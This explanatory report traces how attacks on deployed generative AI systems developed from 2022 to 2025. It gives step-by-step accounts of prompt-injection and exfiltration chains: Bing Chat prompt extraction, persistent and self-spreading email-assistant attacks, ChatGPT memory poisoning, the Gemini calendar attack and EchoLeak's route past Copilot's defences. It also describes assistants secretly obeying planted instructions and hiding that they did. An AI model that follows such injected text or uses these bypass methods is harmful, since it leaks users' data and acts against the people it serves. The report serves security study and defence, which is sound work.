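# How attacks on deployed generative AI changed in 2025 compared with 2022 to 2024

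## How deployed generative AI systems are attacked

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to instructions. Most people use them through a larger product, such as a chatbot, programming tool or office assistant, in which a company has connected a model to an application, stored data, outside tools and user accounts. A deployed generative AI system is that whole arrangement, once the public or an organisation is using it. Attackers can target any part of it, and people can also use a model that works properly for fraud or other harm. The mix of these activities in 2025 differed from the mix in 2022 to 2024, but opinions vary on which change mattered most.

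### One request to an email assistant

A company's staff might use an assistant that searches their mailboxes, summarises messages and sends replies. An employee might ask it to summarise the day's unread email. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues built a simulated assistant of this kind as the target for a public hacking contest, so its workings are unusually well documented (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025).

The application starts with the system instructions (often called the system prompt), in which the developer sets out the assistant's job and limits. An outsider can't normally edit these instructions but may be able to read them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites researchers who extracted more than 60% of such prompts from certain models with a small set of fixed queries. The application then adds the employee's message. An attacker can control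 that message only by being a user, which is easy with a public chatbot, or by taking over a user's account.

The next component is the retriever, which searches for emails and copies their text into the model's input. The attacker needs no account here, because anyone who knows an employee's address can send text to the mailbox. In the harder levels of the contest, the simulated user asked about a particular topic and the retriever returned the ten most relevant emails, so contestants had to write an email that would rank among them. Some teams used the subject line to do this.

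The model processes the combined text and produces either an answer or a tool call. In this case, the tool call is a line naming the send-email function, a recipient and some content. An attacker who cannot change the input may have compromised the model earlier, through its training data or a tampered copy of the model file.

The application then executes the tool call with the employee's permissions. Security engineers call this weakness a confused deputy, meaning a component that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The damage depends partly on the tools. An assistant that can send email can send the company's secrets to a stranger, whereas one that can only summarise cannot do so directly, though it can still give the employee a false summary. In an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, the result of each action also goes back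 into the model's input, so every web page or file the agent opens can carry an attacker's instructions.

Finally, the application displays the output, which can leak data even without a tool for sending email. If the display loads images from the web, an instruction in an email can lead the model to write an image link with private text in its address. When the employee's software loads the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server. Moving private data out by this or any other method is called exfiltration.

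Generative AI systems depend on web servers, software libraries, cloud accounts and access keys, like any other online service. An attacker who compromises these doesn't need to send a cleverly written email.

The contest's 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which came to 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 of those made the model call the tool correctly, and only about 3,000 also got past the defences. The proportions don't carry over to real mailboxes, since the contestants knew which defences they faced and weren't penalised for failing. But an email attack still works only if the retriever selects the email, the filters miss it, and the model follows its instructions and calls the tool with the right details.

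### Why instructions and data run together

The email attack works because of how language models take in text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's entire input as one continuous stream of tokens, or word fragments, which includes system instructions, the user's message and retrieved emails. Developers use role tags to mark each stretch as system text, user text or tool output, and they train the model to rank system text above user text and to treat tool output as information only. But the tags are also tokens in the stream, and only training makes the model respect them.

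Ye and colleagues tested this habit. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages of web text inside each kind of tag so that the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. Then they ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The results depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. The classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text.

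Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is only a correlation, but a second test comes closer to showing that the confusion causes attacks to succeed. When Ye and colleagues reworded text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping its argument but removing the imitated style, attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

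Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the standard database language, into a web form that asks for, say, a surname, and the database runs it as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with a placeholder and supply the surname separately, so that the database treats whatever the attacker types as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current language models have no equivalent defence, because they don't distinguish commands from values and only predict the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and he advises developers to limit what the surrounding system can do when the model goes wrong.

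NIST also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, and its account is largely compatible with David C's, since both trace the problem to the mixing of data with instructions. David C warns that an engineer who hears "SQL injection" will expect a complete fix.

A model can follow instructions contained in its data even when no attacker put them there. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up Microsoft's Phi-3 as an email client, told it never to act on requests inside emails, and asked only for a summary. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked for a confirmation, and the model called the function to send one.

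They also devised a way to measure the problem. Each of their 9,160 test items has a task, a text to process, an extra request and a "witness", a word likely to appear in the output only if the model carries out the extra request. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, the extra request asks for the name for a group of crows, and the witness is "murder". The model runs twice, first with the extra request among its instructions and then with it inside the text. The separation score is the share of items with the witness in the first output that do not have it in the second. It would be 1 for a model that never carried out requests inside the text and close to 0 for one that treated them like its instructions. None of the models tested scored high, and the usual remedies of better prompts and further training either raised the score only slightly,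 if at all, or made the models less useful.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since tried to build the boundary into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the numerical representation of every data token, so that the same word has a different representation as data than as an instruction. The design scored better at separating instructions from data, without any dedicated safety training. The flaw therefore comes from how developers currently build models and need not be permanent, though a better score still falls short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

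### The classes of attack

Prompt injection is only one way to attack or abuse these systems. The table lists the classes of attack and abuse that this report uses to compare 2025 with earlier years, and all its examples are invented.

| Class | What someone does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Types input that makes a model follow their instructions over the developer's | A customer's message leads a shop's chatbot to approve a refund that its instructions rule out |
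| Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in content that the model reads for someone else | A supplier hides a line in an invoice, and the assistant that summarises it for a clerk forwards the clerk's bank letters |
| Jailbreak | Writes an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or told it to refuse | A user presents a forbidden request as a scene in a play, and the chatbot answers it |
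| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters material in a model's training data | Someone buys a lapsed web address that a training set still lists and fills the page with praise for an unsafe code library |
| Model extraction | Sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or copy its behaviour | A rival firm sends a translation service two million sentences and trains a copy on the replies |
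| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a package, model file or service that the target system trusts and loads | A stranger uploads a model file containing hidden code, which copies an engineer's passwords when she opens it |
| Attack on the serving software | Exploits a flaw in the programs that run a model or connect it to a network | An intruder finds a clinic's model server open to the internet and reads the stored conversations |
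| Stolen model access | Uses another party's account or keys to run a paid model | A student leaves an access key in public code, and a stranger resells chatbot time on it |
| Misuse | Uses a working model for a harmful purpose | A fraudster has a chatbot write fake payment demands in six languages |

A model file can contain a working program because some file formats run code when loaded. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, point out that attackers who use such a format are exploiting an intended feature, and they recommend formats that hold only the model's weights. Model extraction resembles distillation, a routine technique in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the owner has authorised the copying. The trade press usually calls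 stolen model access "LLMjacking".

Specialists dispute the distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking more than any other. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) defines injection as a technique and jailbreaking as a goal, and considers surveys that list them side by side confused. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats them as successive steps. Injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input, and a jailbreak then removes a refusal that would have stopped the attack. The second step isn't always necessary, since an assistant whose job includes forwarding messages hasn't been trained to refuse to forward them. Under the definitions in the table, a single email can be both an injection and a jailbreak, so a tally by class may count one incident twice.

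A larger difficulty in comparing years is that the specialist taxonomies leave out many conventional attacks. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that ordinary security measures are in place, so they exclude, for example, the theft of a model by someone who breaks into the server. Brodt and colleagues exclude conventional software exploits, such as memory corruption, in applications that contain a model. These exclusions are reasonable for studying what is new about AI, but a reader who treated either taxonomy as a full account of what went wrong in a given year would miss most of the leaked keys and all of the open servers.

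### What counts, and how firmly

An attack requires an attacker, so a chatbot that invents a court case has not been attacked, even if the error does real harm. The comparison also excludes the Phi-3 model that answered the team-event email, because nobody attacked it either, although a malicious sender would have used the same weakness.

In misuse, someone uses a system to do harm without compromising it. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write payment demands, the chatbot works as its makers intended, and the victims are the people who receive the demands. In an injection or a server break-in, the victims are usually the system's owner or its users. Misuse and attacks on the system can occur together. If someone steals an account, jailbreaks the model and uses it to write fraudulent letters, the theft and the jailbreak are attacks on the system, and the letters are misuse. NIST's category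 for this overlap, "misuse enablement", covers attempts to get round the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's use.

Reports of attacks also differ in how much they establish. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. The public CVE list numbers known software flaws, and the companion CVSS scale rates their severity from 0 to 10. A demonstration establishes more, because researchers have carried out the attack. They usually tell the vendor before they publish. An attack in the wild is a malicious attack on a real target.

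The field's vocabulary blurs these distinctions. The full title of *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls a flaw that let one crafted email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot a "real-world" exploit, but "real-world" here means that the product was in commercial use. Researchers at Aim Labs had reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and a fix was out by the time *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) discussed it in June, so it counts as a demonstration. The email contest was also a demonstration. It produced hundreds of thousands of attack attempts but no victims, so the number of attempts alone can be a poor guide to harm.

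There are three competing accounts of attacks in 2025. The first is that the main change was the hijacking of assistants and agents through the content they process. Brodt and colleagues support this view, arguing that prompt injection grew within three years from a way to manipulate a chatbot's replies into a multistep method of delivering malware. The second is that ordinary security failures, such as leaked keys, exposed servers and tampered packages, caused most of the damage. The third is that the misuse of working models outweighed both. These accounts are not all about the same quantity, and a new technique could well be the main change in a year when older ones caused larger losses.

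## The record of attacks from 2022 to 2024

### Early attacks on chatbots

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some developers with paid access to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had built products that added the user's text to the end of a fixed instruction. On 11 September the researcher Riley Goodside posted examples of how this could fail. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. The model printed the taunt, even when he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022) proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He also showed that the same method could make the model reveal the developer's instruction, which a start-up might regard as its main trade secret.

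Goodside made the flaw famous, but researchers at Preamble, an AI safety start-up, had published it in an academic paper a few days earlier. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), a reader signing as Jon Cefalu of Preamble wrote that he had discovered the flaw on 3 May and disclosed it privately the same day.

People quickly found ways around proposed defences. Goodside tried putting the user's text in quotation marks and formatting it as data, but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got round this. Others suggested having a second model check for attacks, so Marco Buono wrote an attack with an extra line addressed to that model. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had no idea how to beat it reliably.

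The first well-known target was a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3. Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, had set it up to reply positively to tweets about remote work. On 15 September users discovered they could give it orders. It told one of them what its instructions were, and told another that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Hundreds of people joined in and the bot shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). Strangers had attacked a live product, but the company suffered little beyond embarrassment. Willison told the reporter that the attack probably doesn't matter much if only the person typing sees the output.

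In February 2023, the day after Microsoft announced its search chatbot, Bing Chat, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to print its hidden instructions by asking what was at the start of the document. The instructions included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reports that Liu's original request had stopped working by that Friday, that he soon found another that worked, and that Microsoft later confirmed the text was genuine. Users were also jailbreaking ChatGPT throughout these months. In nearly all of these early attacks, the attacker was the user, and the most likely harm was to the reputation of the company that ran the chatbot.

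### Web pages that turn an assistant against its user

Bing Chat could read web pages, so people other than its user could send it text. In *More than you've asked for* (February 2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described how attackers could exploit this. In this method, which they called indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

They tested the idea on a set of mock assistants and on Bing Chat itself. The mock assistants were built on OpenAI models and had tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so no attack reached a real website or mailbox. Bing Chat could read whatever page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. To test it, the researchers used web page files on their own machines and put instructions in the files' comments, which an ordinary reader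 of the page would not see.

In one Bing Chat session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link with the name in its address, which would have sent the name to the attacker. The hidden prompt had instructed the model to be persuasive without arousing suspicion, but hadn't suggested topics or techniques. In another test, Bing Chat told the user that they had won a gift card and needed to verify their account.

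Microsoft's filters made Bing Chat end a conversation if the user typed a known jailbreak, but they didn't stop it from following the same kind of text when it came from a web page.

The mock assistants allowed more ambitious attacks:

- An email told the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them, so that other people's assistants would read it and do the same.
- An assistant saved part of an attack in its notes. The researchers reset it, and it behaved normally until the user asked about the last conversation, at which point it read the note and came under the attacker's control again.
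- An assistant checked a mock attacker's server for new orders before answering each request.
- A 34-token instruction hidden in a Wikipedia article sent the assistant to a second page, where the attacker could place instructions of any length.

Nearly every technique that alarmed people in 2024 is on this list. But these were demonstrations in which researchers played both attacker and victim, and Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often the attacks succeeded. They reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, though an attack on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, worked much less well in larger programs. They told OpenAI and Microsoft about the problem and did not plant anything on the public web.

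There were hints that the method would work against deployed systems. Some people had put instructions for chatbots on their personal pages. Bing Chat also gave hostile replies to one user after it looked him up and found a critical post he had written about it, though no attacker was involved. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (1 March 2023), Willison called it "a huge recipe for trouble" to let chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted sources.

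### Getting training data out of ChatGPT

Some attacks needed neither tools nor planted text. Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, and the models memorise some of it word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT repeat memorised text, although OpenAI's further training of the model to behave as a conversational assistant had appeared to prevent this.

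*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a summary by the researchers who ran the attacks, describes two attempts to make the model behind ChatGPT reproduce its training data. The researchers first gave the model random scraps of web text and asked it to continue them, a method that had worked on other models. Of the 50 million tokens they collected, only 0.02% belonged to a passage copied from the web. They then asked the model to repeat a single word endlessly. It did so several hundred times before producing other text, much of it nonsense but some of it an exact copy of training data. In the most productive version of this attack, over 5% of the output was copied.

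OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers gathered nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for exact matches with the model's output. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, which are very unlikely to occur by chance. This method misses any training data that wasn't in their collection, so the results are a minimum. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. These included personal information about dozens of people, such as one person's email signature with contact details. They estimated that a bigger budget would yield about a gigabyte of training data.

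This was another demonstration. The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November. Because the text came from the public internet, the attack did less damage than exposing private conversations would have. It mattered more as evidence of the limits of testing, since ChatGPT had about a hundred million weekly users and apparently none of them had noticed the problem. The researchers also warned that OpenAI could easily block requests to repeat a word, but that this would stop only their particular exploit. The model would still have memorised the data, and someone might find another way to extract it.

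### A count of reported cases

All these cases became public because somebody wanted to show that an attack was possible or to have some fun, so we can't learn from them what most people who abused generative AI were doing. The best attempt to find out for this period is *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's think tank Jigsaw and Google's charitable arm.

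The researchers collected reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a private tool that monitors millions of online sources and a manual keyword search of news sites and blogs. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 191 cases. Two authors read each report independently and recorded the tactics in it, starting from a list drawn from earlier research and revising it as they went. They discussed disagreements until they agreed. They also recorded each actor's goal where the report made it clear enough for an educated guess. The study's definition of misuse includes attacks on AI systems as well as harmful uses of working ones.

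In nearly nine in ten cases, people misused a model's capabilities without attacking the model itself. Most of this misuse required little technical skill. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person. The leading goals were to sway public opinion (27%), to make money from products or services (21%) and to commit fraud (18%). In one case, a finance worker sent $25 million to criminals who had used AI to imitate his colleagues on a video call.

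Because one case can involve several tactics, the study's count of tactics by goal has more entries than there are cases. It has 249, of which 30 are tactics against AI systems:

| Tactic against the system | Research or testing | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 11 | 0 |
| Jailbreaking | 4 | 0 |
| Data poisoning | 3 | 1 |
| Extraction of training data | 3 | 0 |
| Adversarial input (small changes that cause errors) | 2 | 0 |
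| Privacy compromise | 2 | 0 |
| Model diversion (repurposing a model) | 1 | 1 |
| Steganography (hiding messages in a model's output) | 1 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 2 |

Prompt injection was the most common way to attack a system, at 11 of 30, and every recorded instance was research or testing. That count may include some jailbreaks, because the study's example of prompt injection is a jailbreak under the definitions used here. In that example, a user got ChatGPT to list objectionable websites by asking which ones to avoid.

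Marchal and colleagues call the two entries outside research real-world compromises. One is Nightshade, a tool that lets artists make invisible changes to their pictures before posting them, so that the pictures damage any model trained on them. This is data poisoning, but its users are trying to stop companies from taking their work without permission. The other is FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offers uncensored answers. Neither involved a criminal hijacking someone's assistant or stealing from its users, and the study found no attacks of that sort in about fourteen months of coverage.

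Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks and other attacks on models may take place without publicity, that companies may keep attacks to themselves, and that journalists favour sensational stories. Someone who fakes a video of a politician wants an audience, while an attacker who reads a company's files hopes nobody will notice. Relying on the press therefore probably exaggerates the share of cases that involve misuse, though it may not exaggerate the amount of misuse. 404 Media, in *Google: AI Potentially Breaking Reality Is a Feature Not a Bug*, thought the study's method likely to undercount AI-generated harm as well.

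None of the nine tactics against systems covers stolen access to models or attacks on the software that serves them. Both were under way by 2024, but a report of either would have had no obvious place in the count.

The categories also don't deal well with leaks that can be costly but aren't attacks, such as when an employee pastes confidential material into a public chatbot and so passes it to another company. The study's example of "privacy compromise" is a report that Samsung banned ChatGPT on corporate devices after a leak. Yet the study defines that tactic as revealing private information used to train a model, and it lists both recorded instances of it as research.

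### 2024: attacks that persist and spread

The Google study's coverage ends in March 2024, when researchers presented a self-replicating email worm called Morris II. Brodt and colleagues treat 2024 as a turning point. They reviewed 36 incidents and studies and recorded the stages of each attack. By their account, attackers in 2023 got an instruction into the model, sometimes overcame a refusal, and went straight to their goal. Of the twelve entries for 2024, five also persisted beyond a single exchange and three spread to other agents, users or applications.

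Morris II was a research demonstration of a worm that spreads between AI email assistants. The attacker sends an email containing instructions, which sits in the recipient's mailbox until an assistant retrieves it as relevant to some task. The instructions use role play to get past the model's refusals. They then make the assistant leak private data or send spam, and copy the instructions into its outgoing messages. When another person's assistant reads one of those messages, the cycle can repeat without further work by the attacker. Brodt and colleagues name no victims of the worm.

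Brodt and colleagues slightly overstate the novelty of Morris II when they call it the first attack to pass through five stages. Greshake and colleagues had already made a mock email assistant forward an attack to a user's contacts, and had made another mock assistant save an attack in its notes. Brodt and colleagues credit that earlier work with neither persistence nor spread, which fits its tests on Bing Chat but ignores those on the mock assistants. In 2024, then, the ideas behind attacks changed less than the range of commercial products on which researchers could show them working.

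Slack AI, the assistant built into the workplace messaging service Slack, was one such product. In an attack published in August 2024, a message in a public channel contained malicious instructions. It stayed in the workspace until the assistant retrieved it, when the instructions overrode the assistant's own and caused a leak from private channels. The assistant was a confused deputy because it could read conversations that the message's author could not. An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot the same month began with a malicious email and extracted one-time login codes. It relied on special characters that a model can read but most applications don't display. Brodt and colleagues present both attacks as evidence of what attackers could do to office software, and do not report that anyone used them to steal from a company.

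An instruction in an email or a Slack message has an effect only when the assistant retrieves it. ChatGPT's memory feature removed this limit because it stores facts about a user and adds them to later conversations, whatever the subject. In September 2024, an attack showed that a web page could get ChatGPT to save an attacker's instructions in memory if the user had ChatGPT read the page. The instructions told the model to keep sending data out, and they were added to every later conversation.

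In a second attack on the same feature, in October, the attacker planted a memory instructing ChatGPT to keep checking a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for new commands. By editing the page, the attacker could change what the victim's assistant did long after the original injection. Greshake and colleagues had described this kind of remote control in 2023, but now the target was a product that people used every day. In another October demonstration, a computer-operating agent built on Anthropic's Claude visited a malicious web page and ran the attacker's software. Both attacks were again demonstrations, with no reported victims.

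In November, a player in a public contest got Freysa, an AI agent in control of a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer about $47,000 by writing to it directly. Brodt and colleagues attribute the result to social engineering, such as posing as an administrator, and to confusion over what one of the agent's tools was for. They call it a heist and the first real-world financial impact of an attack of this type. But the contest invited people to try this, so the incident is better counted as a demonstration with real money than as an attack in the wild.

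## The view that hijacked assistants and agents were the main change

By the end of 2024, researchers had made commercial assistants leak private messages, store an attacker's instructions in memory and fetch new ones from a web page. People who see hijacked assistants and agents as the main change in 2025 think these weaknesses became far more dangerous that year because companies gave models more to do. A chatbot that follows an attacker's instructions usually gives a bad answer, which its reader may notice and ignore, but an agent may send a file or run a program before anyone looks.

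OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of the main software risks, and it has given this view considerable support. In December 2025 it released a list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. In it, three leaders of that work, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), wrote that generative AI had gone in one year from helpful chatbots to autonomous agents that plan and act.

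OWASP followed the list with a report on agent security, published on 3 June 2026 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition described plausible threats, whereas the 2026 edition cites numbered software flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories on its list for agents. However, some of the report's most striking cases began with a tampered package or tool, so they also support the view that ordinary security failures caused most of the damage.

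Ariel Fogel, who co-led the report, told a conference that month that a successful prompt injection can now trigger a chain of real actions, rather than just produce a bad answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* also reports his complaint that most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, attribute the change to how people now use models. They argue that defences designed for systems that only take in and return text work less well once a model reads outside data and operates tools. For example, a filter that checks a chatbot's answers for offensive or dangerous material would not flag a short command to delete a folder. The agent may also act before a human reviewer can step in.

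Security practitioners have also become more concerned about models that can take actions. OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models, which it updated in August 2026, includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom to act than it needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that this entry rose from sixth place to third. The ranking reflects practitioners' concerns, which may differ from what attackers do.

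### Prompt injection as a way to deliver malware

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, make the most detailed case for this view. Like David C, they object to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, partly because they think the comparison understates the damage. A SQL injection usually affects only the database it reaches, while a prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to use, which may include email, a camera or a command line.

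Some researchers call the injected material "promptware" and define it as text, images or sound that makes a model behave like malware by misusing the application's permissions. An attacker using ordinary malware has to get a program onto a machine and make it run, whereas promptware can be a paragraph of English that the victim's own assistant carries out. Promptware is less predictable than a program, since the same text may work once and fail the next time, but it can still steal files, spy on people or install conventional malware.

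Security specialists often divide a break-in into a sequence of stages, called a kill chain, to find places to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues, including Ben Nassi, propose seven stages for promptware. One of their worked examples comes from *Invitation Is All You Need*, an August 2025 study that Nassi co-wrote. In that study, researchers attacked Google Assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini model, by sending the victim a calendar invitation.

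| Stage | What happens | In the calendar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the model's input | The victim asks about their calendar, and the assistant reads an invitation with instructions in its title |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions overcome a refusal or a limit that the developer set | They persuade the model that its job is now to open links |
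| Reconnaissance | The model looks for files, tools and other things the attacker could use | Does not occur |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond a single exchange | The invitation stays in the calendar, where the assistant may read it again |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the model new orders | Does not occur |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications, devices or users | The assistant opens the Zoom video-calling app |
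| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Zoom streams video of the victim |

Several of these terms mean something slightly different here than in conventional hacking. Privilege escalation normally means gaining control of a more powerful account. In promptware the account stays the same, and the "privilege" is the model's willingness to use abilities it already has. Hackers normally do reconnaissance before they break in, but in promptware the injected prompt makes the model do it afterwards. In an August 2024 demonstration, a prompt made an application's model check what it could access and choose its next step accordingly. The calendar attack didn't need this stage, because the researchers wrote it for a particular product.

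The weaker form of persistence depends on the assistant retrieving a stored email or invitation. The memories planted in ChatGPT in 2024 are an example of the stronger form. Command and control requires some form of persistence and an application that fetches material from the internet. An attacker needs neither stage if one exchange is enough.

The calendar attack also used a delay to get around a defence. Some developers have the assistant decide on its actions before it reads any outside content, so that nothing in an email or invitation can add another. The attackers therefore wrote the invitation so that the assistant would open the video call only after the user said something like "thank you". The assistant then carried out the instruction as part of its response to that new message.

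The researchers also used calendar invitations to control home devices. Brodt and colleagues mention internet-connected windows, lights and heating as devices an attacker could operate this way. An assistant with these connections can affect someone's physical safety, unlike the Twitter bot that users taunted in 2022.

Brodt and colleagues present the stages as an aid to thinking and accept that attackers may skip or combine them. None of their 36 cases includes more than five of the seven stages. The later cases generally pass through more stages than the earlier ones, but this may partly reflect what researchers chose to attempt and publish. The number of stages is also a poor guide to severity. The October 2024 attack on Claude's computer-operating agent had only three stages, but it ended with the attacker's software running on the machine.

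The attacker kept sending new orders through the model itself in only two of the cases. In the other attacks that led to continuing remote control, the injected prompt got the agent to run a conventional program, which then gave the attacker that control. This fits the claim that prompt injection has become a way to deliver malware. The method of entry was the new part of those attacks, and a security team could detect what followed with tools it already had.

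Their evidence of actual theft is weak. They cite a bot called aixbt, which lost about $100,000 in cryptocurrency in March 2025, as an example of promptware that steals money. But according to the headline of the news report they cite, a hacker had gained unauthorised access to the bot's dashboard. If so, the thief may not have needed to fool the model.

### EchoLeak step by step

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much an attacker could do with a single email to an ordinary office worker. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's email, document and chat programs, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. The flaw (CVE-2025-32711) has a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

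Copilot already had defences against this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral describe a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming content and a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. There was also a content security policy, a browser setting that restricts the websites from which a page can load images. The attack got past all of them:

1. The attacker sent an email that read like a normal business request to the person receiving it. It never mentioned Copilot or AI, so the classifier didn't recognise the instructions as meant for a model.
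2. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot then searched for relevant material and retrieved part of the email along with the company's own documents.
3. The instructions directed the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and add it to the end of a web address. Copilot put this address in its answer.
4. The link filter should have removed it. But Markdown, the notation Copilot used to format its answers, has two ways of writing a link. In the less common one, a label appears in the text and the address appears further down. The filter missed this form.
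5. A link alone would have leaked nothing until the employee clicked on it. The attacker therefore had Copilot present the address as that of an image, which the employee's software tried to load automatically.
6. The content security policy blocked images from unknown websites but allowed them from a Microsoft Teams address. A service at that address would fetch any other web address it received. The attacker sent the image request through this service, which passed the stolen information on to the attacker's server.

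The email also included an instruction never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, with no sign that an outsider's email had influenced the answer.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs made retrieval more likely in the second step. They divided the email into several sections, each introduced as a complete guide to a common subject, such as taking on new staff or arranging leave, and put the instructions in every section. An employee who asked about any of these subjects was likely to bring a section into Copilot's input.

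People call the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't need to open a link, or even the email. But the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. In a company that relied on Copilot, an attacker could expect this to happen eventually but couldn't control when.

Aim Labs built a working version and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft was working on a fix by April and installed the full fix on its own servers in May. The public advisory and Aim Labs' account appeared on 11 June. Microsoft said that customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw. Customers may still have been affected without knowing it, since the attack left victims so little to notice, but neither Reddy and Gujral nor Willison names any victim.

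Reddy and Gujral regard EchoLeak as the first known case in which prompt injection became a practical way to steal data from a working product, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison thought it less new, calling it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. The August 2024 attacks on Slack AI and Copilot itself support his view. EchoLeak is important mainly because it succeeded against a major product whose maker had built several defences against prompt injection.

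### Attacks on coding tools, sales agents and browsers

The same technique had different effects in other products, depending on what the model could access. Brodt and colleagues consider the most severe result to be remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. Coding assistants are an obvious target because many can run commands, and they often have access to passwords and keys.

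GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-53773. The researcher Johann Rehberger described it in August 2025. An attacker could place instructions in source code, on a web page or in an "issue" (a bug report or request posted to a software project). When the programmer's assistant read them, the instructions bypassed a control on its actions and made it run the attacker's code. The instructions could also persist without the assistant retrieving the original text again. The attacker could then install ransomware or begin a conventional intrusion without further use of the model.

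The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated a less conspicuous attack on the same assistant that month. Instructions in a GitHub issue led the assistant to add a backdoor, a hidden means of access, to a software project. The change could pass human review, and the programmer who had asked for help would then distribute the attacker's code to everyone who used the software.

Coding tools also feature prominently in OWASP's 2026 report, where 28 of the 53 agent projects tracked were coding agents, according to Help Net Security. The office automation tool n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Anthropic's Claude Code with 22. Advisories can concern any sort of flaw, though, and a project with many users and careful maintainers may publish more of them than a neglected one.

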